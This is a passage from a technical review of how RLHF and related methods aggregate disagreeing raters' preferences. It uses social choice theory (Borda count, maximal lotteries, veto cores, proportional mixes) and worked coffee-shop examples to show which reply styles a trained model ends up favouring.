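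The same researchers prove that the two methods rank replies identically if raters' opinions vary around each reply's average independently and in the same way. That is a fair description of random error, but not of disagreement over qualities that only a minority of raters value, because opinions of a dry joke are likely to vary much more than opinions of a plain summary.

Majorities can lose too, even when they strongly prefer an option. In another of their examples, 60% of people value option A at 10 and the rest at 0. Option B is worth 3 to 90% of people and 1 to the rest, and option C is worth 2 to everyone. The average values are 6, 2.8 and 2, and in every pair a majority prefers the option with the higher average. The Borda count still ranks B above A, by 0.60 to 0.57, because 90% of people prefer B to C, while only 60% prefer A to C.

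Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that no method, however sophisticated, can always recover average satisfaction from a record of which reply won. For example, half of the users in each of two populations might like a joke and half dislike it. In the first population, the fans gain 3 points of satisfaction and the others lose 1. In the second, the fans gain 1 and the others lose 3. The joke raises average satisfaction in the first population and lowers it in the second, but both produce the same labels because the joke wins half the time. Developers who ask raters how strongly they prefer a reply and then discard the answers lose the information that would distinguish these populations.

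### When the majority's favourite loses

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five people rank three colours. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red wins 7 pairwise comparisons, blue 6 and green 2, so a model trained by standard RLHF would lean towards red, although three of the five people put blue first.

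A voting rule is majority-consistent if it always picks an option that most voters rank first. It is Condorcet-consistent if it always picks the Condorcet winner when there is one. Blue is both the majority's favourite and the Condorcet winner, but the Borda count doesn't pick it, so the Borda count has neither property. Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue for replacing the Borda count with maximal lotteries, a rule that picks the Condorcet winner when there is one.

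Red wins only because green is an option. All five people prefer red to green, but only three prefer blue to green, so including green adds two more wins to red's total than to blue's. Without green, blue beats red by three votes to two. A rule with this weakness violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that a third option shouldn't affect the choice between two others.

In the coffee-shop example, the hedged reply had the same effect as green. Without it, the blunt reply would have beaten the joke. In real training, the third option is whatever else the model happens to write, so a developer could change which trait wins by changing the replies that raters see, even if no rater changes their mind.

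The Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the three people who favour blue had put red last, blue would have won with 6 points, against 5 for green and 4 for red. In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) think such tactics are less of a concern when there are very many possible replies and the result is a scoring rule instead of a single winner.

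### Averages can favour the joke or the hedge

Averaging picked the dry joke in the first coffee-shop example, but small changes to the scores produce the opposite result. Suppose the same ten people score the same three replies as follows:

| Reply | Six raters | Four raters | Mean | Comparisons won (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt opinion (D) | 4 | 1 | 2.8 | 12 |
| Hedged summary (H) | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 10 |
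| Dry joke (W) | 1 | 5 | 2.6 | 8 |

Averaging now picks the hedge, which nobody ranks first. The blunt reply beats each of the others by six votes to four, so it wins under both majority vote and the Borda count.

The four fans of the joke still give it a 5, but the other six raters now give it a 1 instead of a 3. If those six had given it a 2, its mean would have been 3.2 and it would have won again. So under averaging, whether a quality that a minority values wins depends on how much everyone else minds it, as well as on how much the minority enjoys it.

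More generally, suppose a share q of raters gives the joke a high score L, the rest give it a low score M, and everyone gives the hedge a score h. The joke has the higher mean when

q × (L − h) > (1 − q) × (h − M)

If 40% of raters love the joke and score it 5, and the hedge scores 3, the joke has the higher average as long as the other raters score it less than 1.33 points below the hedge. If only 10% love it, that limit shrinks to 0.22 points, and nearly everyone else has to be indifferent between the two. The scale also makes it harder for the joke to win, because even a rater who thinks it makes the whole conversation can't score it above 5.

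Which case is more realistic depends on the trait. Higashi's analysis of joke ratings tentatively found little sign of opposite tastes, which would favour the joke. There is no comparable evidence on bluntness.

The Borda count's rejection of the hedge can be seen as a fault or a virtue. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) treats a similar result as a failure. In its example the voters are prompts instead of people, and the model can't tell the prompts apart, so it must treat them all the same way. One approach is second best on every prompt and has the highest total value, but the Borda count ranks this "compromise candidate" below an approach that comes first on two prompts out of three. When there are exactly three options, one that everyone ranks second can tie for first place but never win outright, because it wins exactly half its comparisons.

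### How much satisfaction a method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss in utility with a quantity called distortion. Each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for each reply. Distortion is the best average utility any model could achieve divided by the average utility the method delivers, for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that users may get half the average utility they could have had.

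Users in this analysis sometimes choose the reply they like less by mistake. A user chooses reply x over reply y with probability σ(b × (u(x) − u(y))), where u is that user's utility and b measures how reliably their choices follow it. (The paper writes b as β, but it is a different quantity from the β that sets the penalty in RLHF.) If users choose their least favourite reply over their favourite 1% of the time, b is about 4.6.

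These mistakes are useful because people who barely care choose almost at random, so their votes largely cancel out, while people who care a lot vote the same way nearly every time. The labels therefore contain some information about strength of feeling. Without such mistakes, the Borda count's distortion can be infinite. The assumption that people make these mistakes is fairly realistic, since participants who repeated their judgments after three days often reversed their slight preferences.

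But comparisons convey only some of the information, because nobody can choose a reply more than 100% of the time. In the worst case, a small minority has a utility of 1 for one special reply and 0 for the rest, while everyone else slightly prefers all the other replies. If b is 4.6, the minority is about 10.5% of users, and everyone else values the other replies at 0.05, every comparison comes out at 50:50. The special reply has about 2.3 times the average utility of any other, but no method that gets one comparison from each user can find it.

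Gölz and colleagues compare RLHF with Nash learning, a method that looks for a mix of replies that no rival mix would beat in head-to-head votes. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in their analysis. The lowest distortion that any method can guarantee from one comparison per user is

(b/2) × (1 + e^(−b)) / (1 − e^(−b))

and Nash learning achieves it. For RLHF the limits depend on whether a penalty holds the model close to where it started:

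| Method | Worst case with no penalty, b = 4.6 | Worst case with a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| RLHF and DPO | More than 2.34, at most 5.5 | Grows at least exponentially with b |

With a penalty, RLHF's distortion can even be unlimited if developers choose the pairs for comparison in certain ways.

In the exponential case, the minority surprisingly wins. There are three possible replies, one of which is very popular but almost never written by the starting model. Most people mildly like the second, while a tiny minority loves the third. Nearly all the comparisons are against the popular reply, which almost always wins. The majority's mild liking therefore barely affects the results, while the minority's enthusiasm gives its favourite a few extra wins and so a higher score. Because the penalty keeps the model from moving to the popular reply, it moves to the minority's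 favourite, and most users get something they don't want.

This requires the replies that raters compared to differ greatly from the replies the model tends to write. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two match. Developers who train on public datasets of other models' replies presumably face a greater risk than those who collect ratings of their own model's replies. The bounds also describe worst cases, so they don't measure how much satisfaction RLHF loses in a typical population.

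### When each pair has one rater

Using one rater per comparison, as is common, gives RLHF a partial defence. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) reports a 2025 result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF respects pairwise majorities and Condorcet winners if a single rater labels each pair. The part about Condorcet winners also follows from the Borda theorem, because when each pair has one label, a reply that wins every comparison has the highest possible count and so gets the highest score.

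However, the majority here is one rater's label on each pair. Suppose each pair in the first coffee-shop example goes to one of the ten raters at random. The blunt reply then wins both its comparisons 36% of the time and the joke wins both of its comparisons 40% of the time, even though the blunt reply is the Condorcet winner among all ten raters. Over thousands of similar prompts, a reward model that can't distinguish between the prompts will be trained on wins in roughly the proportions of the full group, so the result follows the Borda count again. The defence therefore shows that RLHF can reflect the labels it gets, which is a weaker claim than that it reflects the majority of users.

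In the remaining 24% of cases, the labels form a cycle in which blunt beats joke, joke beats hedge, and hedge beats blunt. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a cycle must exist whenever there is no Condorcet winner. No single score per reply can fit a cycle. Dong and colleagues give an example in which each of three replies in a cycle beats the next with a probability of two thirds. To fit these results, the reward would have to fall by 0.69 at every step and still return to its starting value after three steps.

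When several raters judge each pair of replies, developers can change the training formula to follow the majority. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) reports that Xiao and colleagues did this by weighting each comparison according to which reply most raters preferred. The result is Copeland's rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head votes they win. Copeland's rule would have picked the blunt reply in both coffee-shop examples.

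### When the reward model has too few features

The Borda theorem assumes that the reward model can give any reply any score. In practice, a reward model computes scores from features of the text, which limits the scores it can give. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied linear reward models, in which the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. They proved that, for these models, the usual training methods, including Bradley-Terry, can violate unanimity by giving the lower score to a reply that every rater prefers. These methods can also contradict the majority's ranking even when a linear model could have reproduced it. Nasipuri and colleagues found an incorrect value in the proof but say that the result still holds once it is corrected.

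*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) includes an example of how this happens, adapted here by using length and wit in place of its two abstract features. A model learns from a single rater, who cares a lot about wit and a little about length. Reply A is much longer than reply B and equally witty, while reply C is slightly shorter than B and slightly wittier. The rater prefers C to B. But the largest differences among the three replies are in length, so a model with a limited total weight to distribute fits the data best by putting nearly all of it on length. It then ranks B above C, contrary to the rater's preference.

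With several raters, disagreement alone limits the weight a model puts on a disputed feature, because a large weight makes the model badly wrong about everyone on the other side. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail for more complex reward models, specifically polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks. They also show that linear models satisfy unanimity if the comparisons cover all directions of difference evenly, but even then the model can contradict the majority.

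Hollender and Kraiczy acknowledge that unanimity is rare among large groups of raters, and they apply their results mainly to training on a few written principles, with each principle as a voter. The mechanism matters more for character than the unanimity condition does. If few of the pairs that raters see differ in wit, as may be true in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, a reward model may learn little about wit even if every rater enjoys it.

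Dong and colleagues prove that adding features lets the reward model distinguish more replies but also exposes more cycles that no single score can fit. In tests on ratings of jokes and sushi and on comparisons of chatbot answers, an intermediate number of features often fit best.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, from 1951, is the best-known result in social choice theory. It concerns rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. Arrow proved that if such a rule works for any set of rankings, respects unanimous preferences, and ranks any two options without regard to the others, it must be a dictatorship, in which one person's preferences always decide. People sometimes cite the theorem as proof that no fair way of combining preferences exists, but it covers only rules of this kind. Mishra (2023), in *AI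 Alignment and Social Choice*, applied it to RLHF, along with a theorem by Amartya Sen. Sen proved that a rule that works for all preferences and respects unanimity can't also guarantee even two people the final say over a matter of their own.

Conitzer and colleagues describe the usual lesson as practical advice to give up the condition about irrelevant alternatives in order to avoid dictatorship. The Borda count does this, which is why green could affect the contest between red and blue. Dai and Fleisig warn against reading Arrow's theorem as proof that public input can't work, since the properties worth having depend on the decision. They also point out that RLHF is an unusual election because each rater judges only a few of an endless number of possible replies, and the outcome has to be a score for replies that nobody has seen yet.

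The theorem doesn't apply to averaging, which uses scores instead of rankings. In the second coffee-shop example, the means of the blunt reply and the joke are 2.8 and 2.6 whether or not the hedge is available. But averaging requires a 4 to mean the same thing to different raters.

Arrow's theorem also requires a rule that works for every possible set of rankings, and real preferences may be more orderly. Suppose raters differ only in how long they want replies to be, and each prefers whichever reply is closer to their ideal length. By the median voter theorem, majority votes then never cycle, and the median rater's ideal length wins. Arrow's theorem does not imply that combining preferences makes a model bland.

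### Predictions for minority-valued qualities

When raters fall into two camps, majority vote removes what the smaller camp likes, whether that camp contains 10% of raters or 49%, and however much its members care. The resulting model may still have a strong character, as in both coffee-shop examples, where it was blunt. With two camps, majority vote should therefore produce bland replies only if the larger camp prefers them.

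With three or more camps, a bland, hedged reply can win under every rule considered so far. Suppose twelve raters divide equally between those who want bluntness, dry humour and warmth. Each gives their favourite a 5, the hedged reply a 3 and the other two replies a 1. The hedged reply beats each rival by eight votes to four, so it is the Condorcet winner. It also has the highest Borda count and a mean of 3, compared with 2.33 for each of the others, even though nobody ranks it first. This is the clearest way ordinary voting can produce lowest-common-denominator output, and it requires people to disagree about which character they want but share a second choice.

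An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, expect the Borda count to generally favour consensus options, and models trained with it to feel like a safe average. The proofs support a narrower prediction. The Borda count picked the joke in the first coffee-shop example, the blunt reply in the second, and the hedge only when there were three camps. A quality that only a minority values can win under the Borda count, or under averaging, if most other people don't much mind it. An occasional dry aside may therefore be more likely to win than bluntness towards someone who wanted reassurance.

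However, the trained model will rarely give the second-ranked reply. In the second coffee-shop example, a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on all the comparisons would score the blunt reply only 0.27 above the hedge, and the hedge 0.27 above the joke. If the three replies start out equally likely and the penalty β is 0.1, then after reinforcement learning the model will give the blunt reply about 93% of the time, the hedge about 6%, and the joke about 0.4%, although four in ten raters gave the joke full marks.

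## What theory says about vetoes, worst-off groups and distributions

A model can end up almost never giving a reply that 40% of its raters love, and theorists have proposed two kinds of remedy. Vetoes and the worst-group rule protect people from replies they strongly dislike. Distributional targets give each opinion a share of the model's replies. The reply that nobody strongly dislikes is often a hedge, so the first kind of remedy can make a model hedge more, while the second can make it hedge less.

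The two coffee-shop examples make the difference visible. D is the blunt opinion, W the dry joke and H the hedged summary.

| | Six raters | Four raters |
|---|---|---|
| First example | D 4, W 3, H 2 | W 5, H 3, D 2 |
| Second example | D 4, H 3, W 1 | W 5, H 3, D 1 |

### Why a simple veto can disappoint everyone

In the first example, a one-flag veto rejected W and left H, although all ten raters prefer W to H, including the one who flagged W. This can happen because a flag doesn't record what the rater would accept instead. Rejecting W may still be right if the flag marks a real danger that the other nine missed, but if it marks a joke that one person found slightly off, the veto leaves everyone with something they like less.

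A one-flag veto also becomes stricter as the developer hires more raters, which makes the surviving replies blander even if the raters' tastes stay the same. Suppose each rater has a 5% chance of flagging a dry joke and a 0.5% chance of flagging a hedge. With three raters, the joke survives 86% of the time and the hedge 99%. With fifty, the joke survives 8% of the time and the hedge 78%.

### Veto power in proportion to numbers

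Economists have studied vetoes that limit how much each person can block. Ianovski and Kondratev (2020), in *Computing the proportional veto core*, trace the idea to a 1978 procedure by Dennis Mueller. Each voter makes one proposal, the status quo is added to the list, and the voters take turns striking off the option they like least. The one option left is nobody's least favorite, but which option that is can depend on who goes first.

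In 1981 Hervé Moulin extended the idea from individuals to groups. His principle, as *A Note on Rules Achieving Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023) puts it, is that a given fraction of the voters should be able to veto the same fraction of the candidates. With n voters and m options, a group T can veto

v(T) = ⌈m × |T| / n⌉ − 1

options, where |T| is the size of the group and the brackets mean rounding up. The group blocks an option if its members all prefer some set B of other options and have enough vetoes to strike off everything outside B. The proportional veto core consists of the options that no group can block.

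With ten raters and three replies, a group of three or fewer has no veto, a group of four to six can veto one reply, and a larger group can veto two. In the first example:

- The four fans of the joke all prefer W and H to D. They need one veto, to strike off D, and they have one, so they block D.
- All ten raters prefer W to H. They need two vetoes, to strike off D and H, and they have two, so they block H.
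- Only the six other raters prefer anything to W, and they prefer only D. They would need two vetoes and have one, so W survives.

In the second example:

- The four fans again block D.
- The other six all prefer D and H to W, and their single veto is enough to block W.
- Six raters prefer D to H and four prefer W to H. Each group would need two vetoes and has one, so H survives.

The core therefore contains only the joke in the first example and only the hedge in the second. A minority of four can block the blunt reply in both examples, but it can't secure the joke if the majority ranks the joke last.

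Ianovski and Kondratev begin with a society of 100 people whose rankings follow the same pattern as the first example. Sixty rank *a* first, *b* second and *c* third, while forty rank *b* first, *c* second and *a* third. They see a good case for *a* if the options are candidates for president. If the options are meeting times, *b* looks better, because most people could presumably attend, while *a* would leave the hall half empty. A chatbot's default manner is arguably more like a meeting time, since people who can't stand it may leave.

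Moulin proved that the core is never empty. It also never contains an option that everyone likes less than some other option, so it avoids the simple veto's flaw. But it often contains several options. If many voters rank a few options at random, half the options are in the core on average. Another rule must then choose among them, and the choice between the joke and the hedge may depend on that rule.

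### Choosing common ground

Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, applied the core to AI-written statements. They had in mind the Habermas machine, which drafts statements for a group of people who disagree, then picks one by vote. Its voting rule always picks the Condorcet winner, so a slim majority can override everyone else.

A language model can write an unlimited number of statements, so Chooi and colleagues could not count options and instead weighted each statement by the probability that the model would write it. A group with a share s of the voters blocks a statement if all its members prefer the same set of other statements, and that set's combined probability exceeds 1 − s + ε. The smallest ε at which no group can block a statement measures how far the statement is from common ground, with 0 being the best score.

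To test this, they had an AI model play 100 voters with different backgrounds and write 100 statements on each of six political topics. They gave each voting rule only 20 voters and 20 statements. A low score means that no large group has many statements it would rather see. On abortion, a rule that selects from the core scored an average of 0.0008, compared with 0.0075 for the Borda count and 0.0108 for the Habermas machine's rule. Choosing the statement with the most first-place votes scored 0.0865, worse than choosing at random (0.0609). The rules ranked in the same order on real voting data. The measure favours the core by design, however, and a low score doesn't mean that anyone strongly likes the chosen statement.

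The result also depends on what the model tends to write. In the first coffee-shop example, with ε at 0, only the joke survives if blunt replies make up less than 40% of the model's output. Above 40%, the six raters who want bluntness can block the joke, the other four can no longer block bluntness, and only D survives. Adding one paraphrase of D to the original list of three has the same effect. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that near-copies are common in practice because a model's replies to a prompt tend to cluster around a few meanings and styles.

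Chooi and colleagues think the result should depend to some extent on how often the model produces each output. Suppose a model writes 99 neutral summaries and one insult to a minority, and a slight majority prefers the insult. A rule that ignores duplicates sees only two options, so the insult wins. Under the core, even a small minority can block the insult because it is so rare. Chooi and colleagues accept that this approach requires a starting mix of outputs that voters broadly find fair.

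### When the worst-group rule protects a minority

The worst-group rule, or maximin, chooses the reply y with the highest value of

min over groups g of u(g, y)

where u(g, y) is the average satisfaction of group g with reply y. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gives the principle in this form, as the highest expected utility for the worst-off group. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, apply it to individuals, and favour it for consensus statements precisely because it promotes broadly acceptable ones.

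Maximin picks the joke in the first example, where neither group scores it below 3. In the second, the lowest group scores are 1 for D, 1 for W and 3 for H, so it picks the hedge. The proportional veto core makes the same choices, but it bases them on rankings and group sizes. Maximin uses scores and ignores group size, so a group of ten people counts as much as a group of ten thousand.

Suppose everyone gives the hedge the same score and only a minority loves the joke. The worst-group rule (maximin) picks the joke only if the majority also prefers it to the hedge, however much the minority loves it. Averaging can pick the joke even when the majority scores it somewhat below the hedge, if the minority's scores are high enough to make up the difference.

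A rule meant to protect minorities can therefore be worse than averaging for a quality that a minority loves. It protects every group from being badly served, including the majority, whose mild annoyance at a joke counts as bad service if the hedge annoys nobody. When there is no inoffensive compromise, as in the first example, the same rule can favour the minority's choice.

The result also depends on how the developer draws the groups. If every rater is a separate group, one person who gives the joke a 1 can block it, so the rule works much like a one-person veto. If the groups are large, a few people who hate the joke barely change their group's average. A gentler option is to set a minimum score that every group must reach and let another rule choose among the replies that pass. With a minimum of 2, all three replies in the first example pass, and a majority vote could still choose D.

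Maximin can also apply to a mix of replies. In the first example, replying with D half the time and W the other half gives each group an average of 3.5, while W alone leaves the larger group with 3. In the second example, the best mix of D and W gives each group only about 2.7, so H alone is still better, with 3.

### Three things called distributional

A training target can be distributional in three senses, with different consequences for character.

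Soft labels record how annotators' opinions split instead of only the winning label, but ordinary reinforcement learning can then remove nearly all of that split from the model's replies.

A predicted spread of reward describes how much raters disagree about a reply. In the second example, W has a mean of 2.6 and a standard deviation of about 2, while H has a mean of 3 and no spread. The developer still has to decide whether to penalize or reward spread, and by how much. Subtracting half the standard deviation from each mean widens H's lead, while adding half puts W first, so the same prediction can support either a cautious model or a distinctive one.

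A proportional mix concerns the replies themselves. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, reserve the term "distributional pluralism" for this sense. A model has it if

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

where the left side is the probability that the model gives answer y to question x, and the right side is the share of people in population g who would give that answer. Modelling disagreement doesn't by itself achieve this.

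Matching the overall shares also doesn't ensure that people get the replies they prefer. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group choose option A. A model that reverses the two groups' preferences still matches the overall 50:50 split. Similarly, a model could joke as often as the public would like, but mostly with people who dislike it.

### Maximal lotteries mix replies only when majorities conflict

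A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities for the possible replies that no other set of probabilities would beat in a vote. Let M(a, b) be the number of voters who prefer a to b minus the number who prefer b to a. A lottery π is maximal if

Σ π(a) × M(a, b) × π′(b) ≥ 0

for every rival lottery π′, where the sum runs over all pairs of replies. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that Nash learning approximates this rule. They recommend it because, on a result by other researchers, it is the only randomised rule that satisfies probabilistic versions of Arrow's main conditions.

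A randomised rule can still produce the same reply every time. In both coffee-shop examples, D wins each of its votes by six to four, a margin of 2. Suppose the model gives D 60% of the time and W 40%. Its expected margin against a rival that always gives D is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × (−2) = −0.8, so it loses. The only maximal lottery gives D every time, so the model never gives the joke, even in the example where the joke has the highest average score. More generally, *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves that Nash learning has a solution with a single reply exactly when there is a Condorcet winner.

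When there is no Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery mixes replies, but not necessarily in proportion to their support. Suppose four raters rank the replies D, W, H, another four rank them W, H, D, and two rank them H, D, W. D beats W by 6 to 4, W beats H by 8 to 2, and H beats D by 6 to 4. The lottery picks D 60% of the time and W and H 20% each, although D and W have the same number of first-place rankings. D gets the largest share because the only reply that beats it, H, loses to W by the widest margin.

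Changing the payoffs in Nash learning is not guaranteed to fix this. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* that no smooth, learnable payoff based on pairwise preferences can guarantee a single solution that matches a target mix, even if people's choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula.

### Replies in proportion to first choices

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, make proportionality an explicit requirement. Let w(k) be the share of people who rank reply k first, and π(k) the probability that the model gives it. A rule satisfies population-proportional alignment at level α if

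π(k) ≥ α × w(k)

for every reply k, where α is above 0 and at most 1. At α = 1 every reply appears exactly as often as people rank it first. The Borda count and maximal lotteries fail at every level, because both can give a popular reply a probability of zero. With two replies and a split of 50.1% to 49.9%, both rules always give the first reply, and a tiny change in the ratings would switch them entirely to the second.

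Random dictatorship meets the requirement perfectly. It picks a rater at random and gives that person's favourite reply. In both coffee-shop examples, it gives D 60% of the time and W 40%. But it requires knowing which reply each rater ranks first, and pairwise comparisons don't always reveal this. In the second example, D beats H, D beats W and H beats W, all by six to four. Ten people would produce the same results if four ranked the replies H, W, D, four ranked them D, W, H, and two ranked them D, H, W. In that group, four people rank H first and nobody ranks W first.

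Kim and colleagues therefore use an upper limit on the share of people who rank each reply first, which is the smallest share of votes the reply wins against any rival. Their method gives each reply a probability in proportion to its limit. In the first example, the limits are 0.6 for D, 0.4 for W and 0 for H, and the method produces the exact 60:40 mix. In the second, they are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4, so the model gives D about 43% of the time and W and H about 29% each. The model still gives the joke, but it also gives a hedge that nobody ranks first, because the comparisons are consistent with some people ranking it first.

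The guarantee covers only first choices, and it weakens as the number of replies grows. With M possible replies, no method that uses only pairwise comparisons can guarantee every reply more than 2/M of its fair share in all populations, which is 10% for 20 replies. The method does better when few replies are serious contenders. It also limits manipulation. A group with a share w of the population can't raise its favourite above (1 + w)/2 by misreporting, so the ceiling for the four fans of the joke is 70%.

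### One consistent reward or several

Dong and colleagues prove that when people disagree, a single reward model's avoidable error splits exactly into embedding loss, which comes from replies the model can't distinguish, and agreement cost, which comes from preferences that no single set of scores can fit. They call the tension between them the representation-rationalizability tradeoff.

Suppose that in their two-thirds cycle, D beats W, W beats H and H beats D. A reward model that can detect only jokes can't distinguish D from H, so it must give them the same score even though raters prefer H. The resulting error is called embedding loss. If the model can also detect hedging, it can distinguish all three replies, but no three scores can match all three preferences, and this error is called agreement cost. In both cases the model's best option is to predict 50% for every pair, so the extra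 feature doesn't reduce the total error.

Training a reward model to detect humour may therefore be necessary but not sufficient to preserve it. The same tradeoff applies to DPO. Dong and colleagues also find that training the features and the scores together does not guarantee the best balance.

A set of reward functions can fit preferences that no single function can. In the cycle, three equally weighted functions that rank the replies D > W > H, W > H > D and H > D > W reproduce all the two-thirds majorities exactly. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, call a set pairwise calibrated if, for each pair of replies, the weighted share of reward functions that favour one reply matches the share of annotators who prefer it. A set is ε-calibrated if the average squared gap between the two shares is at most ε, so an ε of 0.01 corresponds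 to a typical gap of about 10 percentage points. The method needs the split of opinion on each pair but not the annotators' identities.

Halpern and colleagues prove that a fairly small set of reward functions is enough. Its size grows in proportion to 1/ε, not with the number of annotators. But finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally hard, even for a single prompt. They also prove that a developer can remove reward functions that disagree with the population unusually often without losing much calibration. This should rarely remove a function that favours dry humour, since few pairs of replies differ in humour. A function that always prefers the shorter reply is more likely to be removed, because it would disagree with most raters on many pairs.

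Like other methods based on comparisons, calibration cannot distinguish between populations that produce the same comparison data. In the second coffee-shop example, a set of two reward functions, one copying the six raters and the other copying the four, is perfectly calibrated. So is a set of three functions that copy the alternative population, in which nobody ranks the joke first. If the developer trains one model on each function, the first set produces a model that jokes and the second doesn't. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that many different sets can fit the same data, and they do not aim to recover the real groups.

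### What a mix costs

The table shows the average score across all ten raters and the average score of the less satisfied group.

| Rule | First example | Average | Lower group | Second example | Average | Lower group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional veto core, or worst-group rule without mixing | W | 3.8 | 3.0 | H | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Maximal lottery | D | 3.2 | 2.0 | D | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| Exact proportional mix | 60% D, 40% W | 3.4 | 3.2 | 60% D, 40% W | 2.7 | 2.6 |
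| Kim and colleagues' method | 60% D, 40% W | 3.4 | 3.2 | 43% D, 29% W, 29% H | 2.8 | 2.7 |

A mix can't have a higher average than the best reply in it, so some loss is normal. But in the second example, every rater does worse on average with the proportional mix than with the hedge, which none of them ranks first. The mix averages 2.8 for the six raters and 2.6 for the four, while the hedge scores 3 for everyone.

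Mixing also lowers the share of replies that are the user's favourite, from 60% if the model always gives D to 52%. This is because the model chooses at random without knowing who is asking, so the six get D 60% of the time and the four get W 40% of the time.

Some definitions of proportionality take such losses into account. Blair and Larson use the ex-ante core, which contains the lotteries that no group would want to leave if it controlled only its own share of the probability. The 60:40 mix fails this test in the second example, because all ten raters would switch to the hedge. Blair and Larson find a lottery in the core by maximising the product of everyone's expected satisfaction. If the coffee-shop scores measure satisfaction, that lottery always picks the joke in the first example and always picks the hedge in the second. A model can therefore have a completely uniform character even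 when raters have proportional influence over the outcome.

Drawing a new reply style for each request also has a drawback that scores for single replies don't capture. One user may get blunt replies in the morning and joking ones in the afternoon. Halpern and colleagues suggest sampling a model for each request mainly for creative work, where variety is useful. For personal assistants, they propose choosing the model whose style best matches a preference the user has stated, which keeps the voice consistent.

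Proportionality also conflicts with Condorcet consistency, which leaves no share for any reply but the Condorcet winner. Kim and colleagues prove that no rule can satisfy both, and offer an adjustable setting that moves gradually between them. They tested it on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The fully proportional setting gave each film at least 49% of its fair share and won 60% of comparisons with a randomly chosen film. Standard RLHF won 78% of these comparisons but gave some people's favourites no share.

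*Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) proves that giving each person an equal share of the decision can conflict both with maximising total satisfaction and with minimising inequality. Suppose that in a group of ten, one person gains 0.5 from option A and nothing from option B, while the other nine each gain 1 from B and nothing from A. With equal shares, A is chosen 10% of the time and total satisfaction averages 8.15. Always choosing B raises the total to 9. Making everyone equally satisfied on average requires choosing A two thirds of the time, which lowers the total to about 3.3.

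Guarantees for groups can conflict. *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings* (2026) shows that, for ranked lists, one form of proportional representation can be incompatible with representing groups whose members all rank the same options above the rest. *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (2026), which studies how to represent many rankings by a few, finds that a guarantee called pairwise proportionality is not always possible. It is possible when preferences are single-peaked, as they are if people differ only in their ideal reply length. Proportional treatment may therefore be easier for brevity than for a mixture of humour, warmth and bluntness.

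### Giving different groups different replies

Most of these drawbacks arise because everyone gets the same reply or the same lottery. If the model knew which coffee-shop raters it was answering, it could give D to the six and W to the four. The average score would be 4.4 in both examples, and neither group would score below 4.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, study this option for chatbots that have information about their users, such as saved instructions or memories of earlier conversations. They define distortion separately for each group:

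distortion of group k = best average satisfaction from one fixed lottery / average satisfaction from the model

Both averages are over the members of group k. A value of 1 means the group does as well as it would if the developer had chosen the best single lottery for that group alone. The value can fall below 1 when the model also distinguishes between people within the group.

The algorithm learns from one comparison per user and lets groups overlap, so the same person can count as young, a parent and a coffee expert. With enough data, it gives every group the same worst-case guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population. If nearly everyone in a group shares a favourite reply, and the penalty on moving away from the starting model allows that reply, the group's distortion approaches 1.

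Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with groups based on age, gender, coffee expertise, having children and working from home. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08 under the algorithm, 1.28 under Nash learning and 1.12 when the coffees were served at random. Nash learning, which learns one lottery for the whole population, therefore left the worst-served group worse off than random serving did.

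This approach helps only if group membership predicts taste. Otherwise, no algorithm can improve on the worst-case limit. That is an obstacle for humour and style, since Higashi found that people's taste in art was almost no help in predicting their age or sex. Groups based on users' past ratings or stated preferences may work better. Small groups also need more data. For the same precision, a group that makes up 1% of users requires roughly fifty times as many comparisons in total as a group that makes up half of them. People with rare tastes are therefore the hardest to serve this way, even when the developer knows who they are.

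## Experiments that change how labels are merged

Researchers can test merging rules more directly than with worked examples and proofs by merging one set of real ratings in several ways, training a model on each version and comparing the results. They have run few such tests, partly because few datasets keep each rater's label, as *Whose Gold?* notes. In the fullest comparison, *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried five rules on the same ratings.

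### Five rules, one set of ratings

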